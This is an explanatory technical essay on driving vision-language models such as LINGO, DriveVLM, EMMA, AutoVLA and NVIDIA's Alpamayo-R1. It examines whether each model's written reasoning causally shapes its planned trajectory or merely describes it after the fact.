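Editing the image is a better test for this kind of text than it was for the two policies behind the truck, because the most commentary can do is name a real cause of the action, and the edit checks whether it does. If the commentary gives the truck as the reason for the action, masking the truck should change the controls.

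### LINGO-1

Kim and colleagues doubted that anyone could get drivers to report reasons for all their actions. Five years later, the London company Wayve had its expert drivers attempt nearly that. According to Heaven (2023), in *This driverless car company is using chatbots to make its vehicles smarter*, they explained aloud as they drove why they sped up or slowed down and which hazards they had noticed. LINGO-1 combines such commentary with video and a second-by-second record of the car's actions. This is better evidence about human driving than the 2018 annotations, because a driver knows things that an onlooker has to guess. But the reasons are still the driver's, and the network that drives Wayve's cars may brake for different reasons.

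LINGO-1 produces running commentary and answers typed questions. In a demonstration for Heaven, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, played recorded footage, jumped to a random moment and typed "Why did you stop?" The model answered that the traffic light was red. Footage of a red light and a stationary car is enough to produce that answer, whether a person or a network was driving.

Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer* that Kendall put LINGO-1 at about 60% of human accuracy, a figure that had doubled in a month. A benchmark that Wayve's researchers published that December, *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gives some idea of what such a figure can measure. They put 500 questions about short driving clips to people and models, and used a trained classifier to compare each answer with two human ones. People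 scored 96.6%, and the researchers' own baseline model scored 60.8%. The paper does not identify this baseline as LINGO-1, so the similar figures may be a coincidence.

Marcu and colleagues built the baseline from a publicly available image encoder, connector and language model, then trained it on questions and answers. No part of it came from a driving controller, yet it answers questions about what the car is doing and why. A language model fine-tuned on the same material without images still scored 38.8%, so a good share of acceptable answers about driving evidently doesn't require seeing the road or having access to the network doing the driving. They state that they did not test driving decisions.

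Wayve described LINGO-1 as an "open-loop driving commentator", but also claimed that it could explain which factors "affected its driving decisions". To do that, LINGO-1 would need some connection to the driving model. Wayve did not disclose in the announcement whether the two models shared any weights or features.

Accounts from outside Wayve do not settle how LINGO-1 was connected to the driving system. Heaven wrote that Wayve had combined its existing self-driving software with a large language model, which suggests shared parts. The Decoder's *Knight Rider Lite* placed the text between perception and action, which seems to conflict with "open-loop", but it also listed integration into the car's closed-loop system as an unsolved challenge. Mao (2023), in *Autonomous Driving Trinity*, summarised Wayve's technical post the day after the launch and treated feeding the reasoning into the driving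 policy as a future plan. Wayve later pursued that plan with LINGO-2. This timing makes it fairly safe to class LINGO-1's text as commentary, but it is still unknown whether its answers came from the same perception as the driving.

### One network, two unconnected outputs

A single network can produce both the commentary and the trajectory without connecting them. *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of driving questions and answers and two models trained on it. In both models, the language model writes every answer from the features of one shared image encoder. These answers include the trajectory, which is written as a bracketed list of coordinates, so there is no separate planning module.

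The training material splits the reasoning into separate questions, such as which objects need attention, what would happen if the car accelerated and turned left, and what the car should do next and why. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, accordingly describe OmniDrive as trained for "implicit reasoning". The model can correctly warn about turning left in one answer without that warning being present when it plans. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether earlier answers stay in the context for the planning question. If those answers do stay, they could influence the path.

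In the published example, the planning answer gives the coordinates first and then explains that this trajectory stays in the lane and avoids obstacles, so the explanation cannot affect the coordinates. GPT-4 wrote such justifications for the training data after receiving the human driver's trajectory, and the model learns to justify its own trajectories the same way.

The sampling test from the previous section doesn't work when the model plans the path before writing the text. Suppose such a model receives identical frames a hundred times, plans to pass the truck on the right in 95 runs and on the left in five, and writes a justification to fit each plan. The text and path agree in every run, which exceeds the 95% ceiling for an action that ignores its text, even though changing the text could not have changed any of the paths. The ceiling applies only when the model samples the text first,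 and here the text varies with the path because the path is one of its causes.

### Why shared features produce agreement

Even if neither output takes the other as input, a shared encoder makes them agree more often than separate encoders would, because both depend on the same features, including any errors in them. Suppose the sentence and the path come from two encoders, each of which detects the stopped truck in 95% of scenes, with independent misses. Both detect it in 90.25% of scenes and both miss it in 0.25%, so the outputs agree 90.5% of the time. If both outputs instead perfectly follow a single encoder with the same 95% accuracy, they agree in every scene, including the 5% in which the text describes a clear lane and the car drives at the truck.

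Real outputs do not follow their shared features so closely. Each is trained for its own task and may come to depend on different information. For example, the sentence may be based on the truck and the path on ego history.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten driving models and three general vision-language models could identify which objects in a scene affect the car or could affect it. At a junction, for example, a green light affects the car now, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk would affect it by stepping out, and a car parked on the shoulder is irrelevant. Across models, accuracy on these questions was uncorrelated with trajectory accuracy, which is some evidence that the two abilities can vary independently. However, a sample of so few models could easily miss a moderate correlation, and a comparison between models doesn't show whether any one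 model's answers match its own path.

In their other, more telling comparison, driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on the causal questions than general models built on the same language backbone. Training a network to drive can evidently damage its ability to answer questions about driving, even though it uses the same weights for both.

### What commentary is still good for

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* distinguishes between language used for training, for online planning, and for explanation after the fact. When a model produces commentary as a separate output, that language is not used in online planning, but it could still be used in the other two ways.

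Learning to write text can improve driving even if the car never generates any, as Lu and colleagues argued for TacitVLA. The robotics study *VLA-OS* (2025) includes a design that uses language output for a training loss but does not generate it when the robot acts. OmniDrive's questions seem to have helped in a similar way, since adding them to trajectory-only training cut one model's collision rate from 3.22% to 1.90% when it received no ego history. Kim and colleagues' design rules out even this benefit, because they froze the controller before training the generator.

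Wayve hoped that questioning LINGO-1 would expose faults faster than combing through video and error logs. That can work if the commentary model and the driving network share an encoder, because a failure to mention a truck is then a reason to check whether the shared features contain it. If the encoders are separate, the omission is evidence only about the commentary model.

Passengers are a more awkward case because fluent commentary could raise their trust whether or not it is connected to the driving. Marcu and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 60% of respondents said they would trust automated vehicles more if they better understood how these work. Kim and colleagues concede that rationalisations can gain acceptance while doing less for understanding.

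The lack of a causal link from the commentary to the driving does offer one protection. Lerrel Pinto, a robotics researcher at New York University, told Heaven that he did not trust language models to be factual and was unsure about letting them run his car. LINGO-1 did not run the car, so if it had described a truck that wasn't there, the passenger would have read a false sentence but the car's driving would not have changed.

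## Text written before the trajectory in one sequence

Seven months after LINGO-1, Wayve announced LINGO-2, which drives the car as well as commenting on the driving. In the press release, which appears in Automotive World's *Driving with Language*, Wayve called it the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads. LINGO-2, DriveVLM, EMMA and AutoVLA each use one language model to generate both the text and the trajectory. If such a model generates the text first, the text can affect the trajectory, which commentary alone cannot do.

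### What a trajectory token can read

A language model computes each new token from the earlier ones through attention. In simplified form, position $i$ gives each earlier position $j$ a weight $\alpha_{ij}$, with the weights summing to 1, and collects a weighted sum of the lists of numbers $v_j$ stored there. For a token that belongs to the trajectory, the sum has three parts:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \in \text{scene}} \alpha_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} \alpha_{ij} v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{path so far}} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

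The scene part covers the image tokens, the ego history and any instructions. The text part is empty if the model generates the path first, so the wording can't affect the path. Generating the text first makes an effect possible, but training can leave the weights on the text close to zero. Even if those weights are large, the path may depend little on what the text says, because the numbers stored for "right" and "left" may have nearly the same effect on the steering.

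Real models repeat this step over many layers, so a token can also influence later ones indirectly. Ordinary attention still gives the trajectory tokens direct access to the scene. Generating the text first therefore allows the trajectory to depend on the text's content, but the text would fully mediate the scene's influence only if training removed the scene's direct contribution. The usual training objectives don't encourage this.

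| Model | Inputs besides images | Text before the path | Form of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINGO-2 | route, speed | typed instruction, if any | action tokens |
| DriveVLM | route, pose, speed | scene description, analysis, meta-actions, decision | waypoints as language tokens |
| DriveVLM-Dual | the same, plus detected 3D objects | the same | output of a conventional planner |
| EMMA | driving command, past positions | four-part rationale | waypoints as plain text |
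| AutoVLA | instruction, speed, acceleration, past actions | four-step reasoning or a fixed phrase | ten action tokens |

### The order of words and path in LINGO-2

According to Wayve's launch post, LINGO-2 has two parts. A vision model turns consecutive camera frames into tokens. A language model takes these tokens, the route and the current speed, and outputs a trajectory and a commentary. The car's controller follows the trajectory.

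The post doesn't state which output comes first, but LINGO-2's own commentary probably followed its trajectory. According to the post, Wayve let people direct the car with typed instructions by swapping the order of the text and action tokens, so that the text became a prompt for the driving. That swap would have been unnecessary if the text already came first. If the commentary did come second, it could describe a planned path but not change it, like OmniDrive's justifications. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also groups LINGO-2 with models that produce latent action tokens, which are internal codes that a further component has to convert into a trajectory.

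Wayve presented its demonstrations as a first indication that the explanations and decisions were aligned. In some of them, the commentary matched the car's movements as it drove. A model that plans first and describes its plan afterwards would produce the same match, so the match doesn't show that the text caused the actions.

The typed instructions are better evidence. In Wayve's neural simulator, LINGO-2 approached the same junction with instructions to turn left, turn right or stop, and the same stopped bus with instructions to wait or overtake. It followed the instruction each time. The path changed with the instruction while the scene stayed fixed, as content dependence requires.

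However, the words came from a person. In the earlier diagram, a typed instruction is part of the observation $o$, so these clips show that language can steer the network, but not whether the model's own commentary ever does. Wayve also selected this handful of examples, and the alternatives in each were all reasonable. An instruction to pass the truck on its blocked side would have been a harder test, though nobody would want a car to follow it.

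Wayve conceded in the same post that it still had to quantify how well explanations align with decisions. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a later model from Wayve and the University of Tübingen in *SimLingo*. They warn that answering questions about a scene helps driving only if the answers align with the actions.

### DriveVLM and the planner that can overrule it

DriveVLM, from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, clearly generates text before the trajectory. Tian, Gu and colleagues (2024) started from Qwen-VL, a general vision-language model with 9.6 billion parameters, and trained it on frames from the current moment and the preceding three seconds.

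The model first describes the weather, the time of day, the type of road and the available lanes. It then names the critical objects, those most likely to affect the car, and gives each an approximate box in the image. Next it analyses the objects' static attributes, motion states and particular behaviours, and predicts how each object will influence the car. For the truck ahead, the oversized load would count as a static attribute, its lack of movement as a motion state, and a driver waving traffic past as a particular behaviour.

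The system uses the route and the car's own pose and velocity only at this stage, when it combines them with a summary of the scene to form a prompt for planning. The model responds with a sequence of meta-actions from a list of 17, such as "slow down" followed by "shift slightly to the right". A decision description adds the object concerned and the timing. The waypoints come last, as ordinary language tokens.

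Because the car's speed enters late, the scene analysis cannot depend on it, while the waypoints can depend on it directly. Tian and colleagues do not say whether the image tokens stay in the context for the planning prompt. If they don't, DriveVLM comes closer to full mediation than the other models here, because all information about the truck has to reach the planner through the written summary or its hidden states. If they do, the waypoints can follow the images even when the summary is wrong.

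Tang and colleagues point out that fixed stages produce too much reasoning in simple scenes, and that an early perception error can carry through a well-organised but incorrect chain. For example, a model that mistakes the truck for moving traffic may then write a logical plan to follow it.

DriveVLM-Dual adds conventional driving software at the model's input and output. At the input, a 3D detector finds objects, and the system matches them with the critical objects by comparing their boxes in the image. The model receives each matched object's coordinates, orientation and past movement as text. If the detector misses an unusual object, the model still has to rely on the image.

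At the output end, a conventional planner takes the language model's trajectory $W_{\text{slow}}$ along with its own features $f$ and computes the final one:

$$W_{\text{fast}} = \text{Planner}([W_{\text{slow}}, f]).$$

The planner receives $W_{\text{slow}}$ but not the text, so "Shift slightly to the right" can affect the car only if it changes $W_{\text{slow}}$ and the planner preserves the change. A neural planner takes $W_{\text{slow}}$ as an input and can learn how much weight to give it. An optimisation-based planner starts from $W_{\text{slow}}$ and improves it step by step according to its own costs. The starting point would make no difference if there were only one best path. But when there is room on both sides of a truck, there are usually two good paths, and such a solver tends to finish on the side where it started. The language model could then determine which side the car passes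 on, while the planner determines the clearance.

The two systems run asynchronously, and Tian and colleagues write that the planner can "selectively" receive the slow trajectory. On Li Auto's test vehicle, each system had its own processor, and the language model took 410 milliseconds on average, long enough for a car moving at 10 metres per second to travel about four metres. If a cyclist appears on the right during that time, the planner may brake while the latest text still contains a plan to shift right. The text would then accurately describe the language model's plan but not what the car did.

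Results on nuScenes suggest that both components contribute. The average displacement error was 0.40 metres for DriveVLM and 0.37 for VAD, a planner without a language model. Combining them reduced it to 0.31. At three seconds, the error was 0.68 metres for DriveVLM alone and 0.48 for the combination. If the combined system received equally accurate slow trajectories, the planner must have moved the three-second waypoint by at least 0.20 metres on average to remove that much error. Such a shift would change the path but could still preserve every manoeuvre the text names.

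### EMMA writes everything as text

Waymo's EMMA (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is built on Google's Gemini and has no separate planner or special vocabulary for motion. It takes the car's past positions as plain text and outputs the future positions as plain text, in metres to two decimal places.

Before it outputs waypoints, EMMA can write a four-part rationale: a scene description, the critical objects with their coordinates, the behaviour of those objects, and a meta-decision. A phrase such as "vehicle at [11.58, 0.35]" locates the obstacle to the centimetre in the same coordinate system as the path, so the text could supply much of the geometry that a short explanation like "nudge right" leaves out.

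The meta-decision has twelve categories, such as "Keep speed, then brake", and all of them describe speed, not steering. For the truck, EMMA might output "Brake, then keep low speed", and the choice of which side to pass on would have to come from elsewhere in the rationale or directly from the images. Someone who checked only whether the meta-decision matched the trajectory could therefore find perfect agreement even if the car steered into the truck, as long as its speed matched.

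Ego history can nearly determine the first second of a path without any rationale, as a published EMMA example shows. The prompt lists two seconds of past motion for a car that is pulling away and has reached 3.98 metres per second, and EMMA outputs 25 waypoints for the next five seconds. The last two speeds, 3.65 and 3.98, imply an acceleration of about 1.65 metres per second squared. If the car kept accelerating at that rate, it would be 4.81 metres ahead after one second and 40.5 metres ahead after five. EMMA's waypoints at those times are at 4.73 and 31.8 metres. A rationale therefore has little room to influence the first second of the path and is most likely to make a difference several seconds out.

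Hwang and colleagues found that adding the full rationale improved planning by 6.7%, but that putting the rationale before or after the trajectory made no significant difference to quality. They conclude that a time-critical application could generate the trajectory first and stop before the rationale. Any benefit from the rationale would then have to come from training, since the model would not generate the text while driving.

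Probability theory makes this finding less surprising. Any joint distribution of text and action can be split in either order:

$$p(z \mid o)\,p(a \mid z, o) = p(a \mid o)\,p(z \mid a, o).$$

The left side generates the sentence before the path, and the right side reverses that order. Two models that learned the same distribution perfectly, one in each order, would produce the same pairs of sentence and path equally often, so their sentences and paths would agree equally well. But replacing the sentence with $z'$ would change the first model's path distribution to $p(a \mid z', o)$ and leave the second model's at $p(a \mid o)$. The finding therefore shows that good driving and matching text don't require the path to be conditioned on the rationale, but it doesn't show that EMMA ignores its rationale when the rationale comes first.

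Hwang and colleagues report that EMMA's outputs are often consistent with one another but that nothing guarantees this. They also tried a faster variant, which reached three frames per second partly by leaving out the explicit reasoning.

### AutoVLA and optional reasoning

Writing coordinates digit by digit is slow, and a language model can produce a path that no car could follow. AutoVLA, from the University of California, Los Angeles, instead adds 2,048 action tokens to the vocabulary of a three-billion-parameter language model. Each token represents a distance forward, a distance sideways and a change of heading over half a second, so ten tokens make a five-second trajectory. At 5 metres per second, the first token of a slight move to the right might represent 2.5 metres forward and about ten centimetres to the right.

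Zhou and colleagues collected the 2,048 movements from recordings of real vehicles, keeping only those that differed by more than a small threshold. Replacing a real trajectory with the nearest tokens introduces an average error of under two centimetres. In their comparison on NAVSIM, switching from waypoints written as text to action tokens raised the score from 71.3 to 80.5 and cut average runtime from 7.65 to 3.95 seconds.

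AutoVLA can drive with or without reasoning. In its fast mode, it writes a short fixed phrase to the effect that the scene needs no reasoning, followed by the action tokens. In its slow mode, it first describes the scene, identifies crucial objects, predicts what other road users intend and chooses a manoeuvre. The fast mode took about 1.1 seconds and the slow mode 10.5. The trajectory in the fast mode is still conditioned on text, but the phrase is always the same and contains no information about the truck.

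The training objective for the actions makes the available routes explicit. With $l$ for the reasoning text, $C$ for the camera frames, $I$ for the instruction and $S$ for the car's state, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid l, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, C, I, S).$$

Zhou and colleagues add this loss to the usual one, which averages over all output tokens. If 490 reasoning tokens precede ten action tokens, the actions make up 2% of that average, so without the extra term a model could reduce its loss mainly by improving the reasoning text. Like any SFT loss, though, the added term can't be used to tell whether the path's accuracy comes from $l$ or from the other inputs.

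Zhou and colleagues then apply GRPO with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{driving}} - 0.3 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.002(L - 400)}},$$

where $L$ is the length of the reasoning. On NAVSIM the driving score runs from 0 to 1. The penalty is about 0.19 for a trace of 700 tokens and 0.09 for none at all, so a long trace has to improve the driving score by roughly 0.10 to be worth writing. Suppose AutoVLA scores 0.95 behind the truck with such a trace and 0.88 without one. After the penalty the totals are 0.76 and 0.79, and training favours skipping the reasoning even though it improved the driving.

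After this training, the driving score was 10.6% higher and the runtime 66.8% lower. The training may preserve text in scenes where writing it helps, but the reward contains no term for agreement between the text and the path. Two traces of the same length therefore receive the same reward if their paths are equally good, even if one recommends passing on the left and the other on the right.

### When training makes the text worth reading

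The way the training text is made nevertheless pushes these models toward content dependence. Li Auto's annotators chose each meta-action by looking at what the car did in later frames. Waymo computed its meta-decisions from the recorded future trajectory. For AutoVLA, a larger vision-language model wrote the reasoning after receiving the true manoeuvre as a hint. In all three cases, the text contains information about the path that may be missing from the images.

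The size of the resulting incentive has an exact expression. The lowest average loss on the trajectory is the entropy $H(a \mid o)$ for a model that ignores the text and $H(a \mid o, z)$ for one that uses it. The difference,

$$H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, z) = I(a; z \mid o),$$

is the mutual information between text and action once the scene is known, measured on the training data. Suppose that in scenes that look identical, half the recorded drivers wait behind the truck and half pass it. A model that ignores the text can do no better than even odds, which costs $\log 2$, or 0.69, on the choice of manoeuvre. If the training text already reads "brake", a model that uses it can avoid nearly all of that loss.

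But if the ego history shows that the car has been braking for a second, the text adds almost no information, and the incentive to use it nearly disappears. Much recorded driving is like this, including many nuScenes scenes, so a model trained on it may learn to use its text in ambiguous scenes and neglect it elsewhere.

The incentive also differs between parts of a text. Once the trajectory tokens can attend to "brake", the path changes little whether the stated cause is a stopped truck or a red light. Training may therefore produce a model whose trajectory depends on its meta-action but not on its justification, which is the part passengers and engineers most want to rely on. The justification can still matter if it influences which meta-action the model writes next, but the images may already determine that choice.

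On the road, hindsight is no longer available, so the model writes "brake" or "pass" without knowing what a human driver would have done. It bases the word on the same scene that the trajectory tokens can read. If the model learned to rely on that word during training, sampling the wrong word can commit the car to the wrong manoeuvre. Researchers have since edited AutoVLA's text to test how much its trajectory relies on the text.

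### What has replaced these designs

Li Auto has moved on from DriveVLM-Dual. According to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving Research Report, 2025* (2025), the company merged its end-to-end driving system and its vision-language model into a single VLA architecture that year to overcome the limits of running two systems. But Gasgoo's *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA* (2025) described MindVLA as based on a dual-system architecture, so the two systems may have been less fully merged than the market report implies. In March 2026 Li Auto unveiled another model, MindVLA-o1. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that it would simulate future scenarios in a latent world model, a learned internal representation of how a scene may develop. Such a simulation can inform a driving decision without being described in text.

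*Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) presents Curious-VLA, which still writes its reasoning before the trajectory. It identifies critical objects, writes an explanation of about 100 words, selects a speed and a command, and then writes four seconds of waypoints as text. This procedure is close to EMMA's. Curious-VLA takes 1.57 seconds per plan, compared with the 9.31 seconds the paper lists for AutoVLA with text waypoints.

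Other recent designs change what the model generates before the trajectory. *Counterfactual VLA* describes a model that drafts meta-actions, then reasons about whether they are safe, and can revise them before it acts. The draft can be compared with the revision to see what changed after the reasoning, although the model has access to the images throughout. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) shortens the text to two to six tokens with fixed driving meanings, such as decelerating or holding at a red light. These tokens condition a generator that produces a continuous trajectory, so the trajectory doesn't have to be generated as a continuation of the text.

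## Text passed to a separate trajectory generator

AutoVLA and EMMA use one network to generate both the text and the trajectory. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, from October 2025, uses a language model to write the text and a second network, the action expert, to compute the trajectory from the language model's internal states. *Alpamayo-R1* aims for a stated decision to "directly condition or control" the trajectory. Whether it does depends on what information reaches the action expert and what the expert learns to use during training.

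The paper treats driving as one sequence, in which each part depends on everything before it:

$$[o_{\text{image}},\ o_{\text{egomotion}},\ \text{Reason},\ \tau].$$

"Reason" is the sentence about the truck, and $\tau$ is the trajectory of 64 waypoints. The language model is Cosmos-Reason, which NVIDIA built for machines that act in the physical world. Its training included 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. About 24,700 more video samples covered driving, with scene descriptions and reasoning traces about what the car should do next. NVIDIA then added 100,000 driving samples that label the critical objects and reason about the next action. The model could therefore write a convincing sentence about a stopped truck before it learned to output a path around one.

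### What the action expert reads

In the attention step described earlier, each position has a value, which is the list of numbers that later positions collect from it, and a key, a second list that helps determine how much weight they give that value. Language models store both in a key-value cache so that they don't have to recompute the whole sequence for each new word.

Alpamayo-R1's action expert reads the cached keys and values for the images, the ego history and the reasoning. It can use them directly because it has the same number of attention heads and the same attention dimensions as the language model. The expert is otherwise smaller, with 2.3 billion parameters compared with the language model's 8.2 billion, according to the model card for the released weights, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025).

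The images and ego history come before the sentence in the sequence, so their cached keys and values don't depend on its wording. If a researcher changes "nudge right" to "nudge left" and recomputes the cache, only the entries from the changed word onward differ. The expert can still use the unchanged image and ego-history entries, which may be enough for it to steer right despite the edit.

The cache also gives the expert much more image data than text to draw on. The released model takes four frames from each of four cameras. At 160 tokens per image, the paper's figure for a somewhat smaller image, these sixteen images would fill 2,560 positions in the cache, while the sentence would fill about 40. The expert could still rely on the text despite this difference, because attention can concentrate on a single word.

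### ORION's planning token

ORION, one of the four models that Manalu and colleagues tested, passes much less to its trajectory generator. A temporal module combines the views from several cameras over time, and a language model then answers a series of questions about the scene, ending with a recommended action and a justification. The trajectory generator receives the embedding of a planning token, a single list of numbers that the language model computes, rather than the text of these answers.

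With $e$ for that embedding, the design amounts to

$$e = f(o, z), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid e).$$

The scene and the text influence the trajectory only through the embedding $e$. This differs from full mediation by the text, as defined earlier, because the language model can attend to the images as well as to its own answers while computing $e$. If training makes the images sufficient, $e$ can encode "pass on the right" even when the recommendation in the transcript is to pass on the left.

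ORION passes its planner one list of numbers, without the separate access to cached images that Alpamayo-R1's planner has. An engineer studying the planner's input therefore has one list to examine instead of thousands, but nobody can read it as a sentence.

### From random noise to a path

The action expert generates all 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature together, using a method called flow matching. During training, it receives a blend of the recorded controls $a$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

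$$a_t = t\,a + (1 - t)\,\epsilon.$$

At $t = 0$ the blend is pure noise, and at $t = 1$ it is the human driver's actual controls. The expert has to predict the direction from the noise to the controls, which is simply $a - \epsilon$. With $v_\Theta$ for its prediction, the loss is

$$L(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert v_\Theta(a_t, o, \text{Reason}) - (a - \epsilon) \bigr\rVert.$$

When the car drives, there are no recorded controls. The expert starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps,

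$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v_\Theta(a_t, o, \text{Reason}),$$

with $\delta = 0.1$ by default, so it reaches a finished set of controls after ten steps.

The sentence could make a difference when, for example, a truck has stopped in the middle of a wide lane, and half the recorded drivers pass it on the right and half on the left. To simplify, one number can stand for the whole path, +1 for right and −1 for left. Flow matching normally uses a squared-error loss, so the best prediction is the average direction over all recorded paths that fit the expert's input.

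An ideal expert that ignores the sentence first moves the value toward 0, the average of +1 and −1, which would steer straight at the truck. If the noise starts at 0.5, the value falls to 0.35 over the first four steps. As the noise fades, a positive value better fits the drivers who went right, and the remaining steps carry it to +1. Noise that starts at −0.5 ends at −1 in the same way, so the random starting point determines the side. An ideal expert that uses the words "nudge right" moves toward +1 from the first step and reaches it from either starting point.

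A researcher who edits the sentence should reuse the starting noise. Otherwise, the path may switch sides by chance, and the researcher could mistake the switch for an effect of the edit. The repeated-sampling test described earlier also works on this design if each run uses fresh noise that is independent of the text.

NVIDIA chose flow matching for reasons related to driving. It compared the flow-matching expert with a model of the same size that output the path as six discrete tokens. With flow matching, minADE fell from 0.681 to 0.644 metres, and the share of paths with comfortable acceleration rose from 44% to 97%. The earlier sections' warnings about open-loop error apply to the minADE result, but the large gain in comfort is hard to dismiss.

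### The cost of the sentence

Most of Alpamayo-R1's computing time goes into writing. NVIDIA measured these times on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell graphics processor:

| Stage | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3.43 |
| Processing the inputs in the language model | 16.54 |
| Writing 40 reasoning tokens | 70 |
| Computing the trajectory in five steps | 8.75 |
| Total | 99 |

A version that outputs only a trajectory takes 29 milliseconds. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 70 centimetres while the model writes its sentence, so any improvement the text makes to the driving comes with this delay.

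The paper gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, and the total is below this partly because the test used five integration steps instead of ten. If integration time grows in proportion to the number of steps, ten steps would bring the total to about 107 milliseconds. Each reasoning token takes 1.75 milliseconds, so a 400-token trace alone would take 700 milliseconds. The limit leaves room for one short sentence, and NVIDIA designed its training labels to be short.

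### Labels that name a cause

Those labels come from Chain of Causation, a dataset that covers 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA's researchers had found that some earlier driving explanations were vague ("be cautious"), some cited background conditions such as sunny weather, and some attributed the driver's action to an event that hadn't happened yet.

Each label avoids vagueness by naming a decision from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering, with at most one of each. The labelling procedure splits the video at a keyframe to keep future events out of the explanation. For a nudge, the keyframe falls half a second before the car starts to leave the centre of its lane. Human annotators first watch only the two seconds before the keyframe and mark the components that could matter, such as a stopped truck on the left. They then watch the six seconds after the keyframe, identify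 the driver's decision, and write a sentence that connects it to components they have already marked. The sentence might be "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side."

A different annotator checks every human label, and a team of auditors rechecks 10% to 20% of them. But human-verified labels make up only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, a program finds moments when the car's meta-action changes, and a vision-language model such as GPT-5 writes the label from the video, the recorded trajectory and the list of meta-actions.

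GPT-5 was also the evaluator. On 2,000 samples, it answered true-or-false questions about the decision, the causal factors and the link between them, and matched human evaluators 92% of the time. Structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on the causal link. This is good evidence that the sentences give sensible reasons for what human drivers did, though it would be stronger if the evaluator came from a different model family than the labeller.

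The labels are an observer's account of a human driver, so they are not evidence about why Alpamayo-R1 does anything. Some of the causes they name also follow from the labelling rules. Annotators are supposed to prefer the most immediate cause, so if a car stops third in line at a red light, the label should name the stopped car ahead and not the light. This rule is reasonable for writing clear explanations, but a network trained on the same clip may learn to brake for the red light, or for both, while learning to write about the car.

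During training, the model learns to predict the words "due to" in the same way as any other tokens. If NVIDIA had replaced them with "near" in every label, the example would read "Nudge right near the stopped truck blocking the left side." The label would contain the same information about the path, and training would push the expert just as strongly to use it. The path could depend on this sentence just as much, even though the sentence would no longer state a cause.

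The keyframe's placement matters more than the label's wording. As the previous section showed, a model gains from using its text only where the text contains information about the path that the other inputs lack. Half a second before a nudge, the ego history doesn't yet show the car moving sideways, but the label already names the direction because the annotator knew what happened in the next six seconds. Chain of Causation data should therefore encourage content dependence more than data from arbitrary moments in recorded drives would.

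When driving, however, the trained model generates a trace for every input, not just those at keyframes. This includes inputs from halfway through the nudge, when the ego history again reveals the manoeuvre.

### Two trajectories from one model

Alpamayo-R1 learns to produce trajectories in two ways. In training, the language model writes each one after the sentence, as 128 tokens, two for each of the 64 time steps. The expert separately learns to produce the same controls by flow matching, and only its output is used to drive the car.

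A caption in the paper says the expert converts the discrete trajectory tokens into waypoints, which would make the tokens an intermediate step between the text and the path. The method section instead describes an expert that starts from noise and reads the cache for the images, ego motion and reasoning. The timings support the method section, because generating the trajectory tokens takes 222 milliseconds, while the whole system needs only 99.

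NVIDIA trains the expert with a stop-gradient on the cache, a design it adapted from a robot-control model called π0.5-KI. Errors in the expert's path would normally lead to adjustments in both the expert and the language model, but the stop-gradient limits them to the expert. If the expert steers badly because the cached states for "right" and "left" are hard to tell apart, that error does not train the language model to make them more distinct. The language model can learn to do so only by predicting its own trajectory tokens.

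The tokens and the expert therefore each give a distribution of paths for a given scene and sentence. Both networks learn from the same recordings, so they should usually produce similar paths when the sentence fits the scene. But the training described so far doesn't make them respond alike to a sentence that doesn't fit. If a researcher inserts "nudge left", the tokens might encode a path to the left while the expert's path keeps to the right. A test of whether the text affects the car therefore has to use the expert's output.

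The same gap affects reinforcement learning. NVIDIA says it uses trajectory tokens partly because they make reinforcement learning easier. The method needs the probability of each sampled output, which a language model computes directly for tokens. One of the rewards is for agreement between the text and the trajectory. But *Alpamayo-R1* doesn't state whether NVIDIA retrained the expert afterwards, or whether the trajectories it scored for agreement came from the tokens or the expert.

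If NVIDIA left the expert unchanged, it now reads a cache from a language model that has changed since the expert learned to use it. The penalty on drifting from the earlier model should keep the mismatch small. If NVIDIA retrained the expert with the flow-matching loss, the expert could adapt, but that loss compares its path with a human driver's and has no term for agreement. Either way, a reward applied to the tokens can influence the driven path only through the sentence and the cached states. NVIDIA could also have rewarded the expert's own path, but the paper describes no procedure for updating the expert that way.

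Retraining is practical. *Alpamayo R1 + Waymo Fine-tuning*, a small project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, first fine-tuned the language model on tokens and then the expert by flow matching. This was supervised training by an outside developer, so it doesn't show what NVIDIA did after reinforcement learning.

### Which released models had reinforcement learning

NVIDIA released the weights of a 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo-R1 on 3 December 2025 and renamed the model Alpamayo 1 a month later. NVIDIA states in the release documentation that the model "has not undergone RL post-training", which is the last stage of training in the paper. Anyone who tests Alpamayo 1 is therefore testing a model trained without the agreement reward.

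Two later releases did use reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model card for Alpamayo 1.5, lists it along with a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2, and support for navigation instructions and user questions. NVIDIA also describes Alpamayo 2 Super as post-trained with reinforcement learning. It first advertised that model as having 32 billion parameters, which left out the action expert. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the whole family, gives the corrected total of 34 billion.

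| Model | Weights released | Language model + expert (parameters) | Reasoning traces in training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 3 December 2025 | 8.2 + 2.3 billion | 700,000 | no |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19 March 2026 | 8.2 + 2.3 billion | 3 million | yes |
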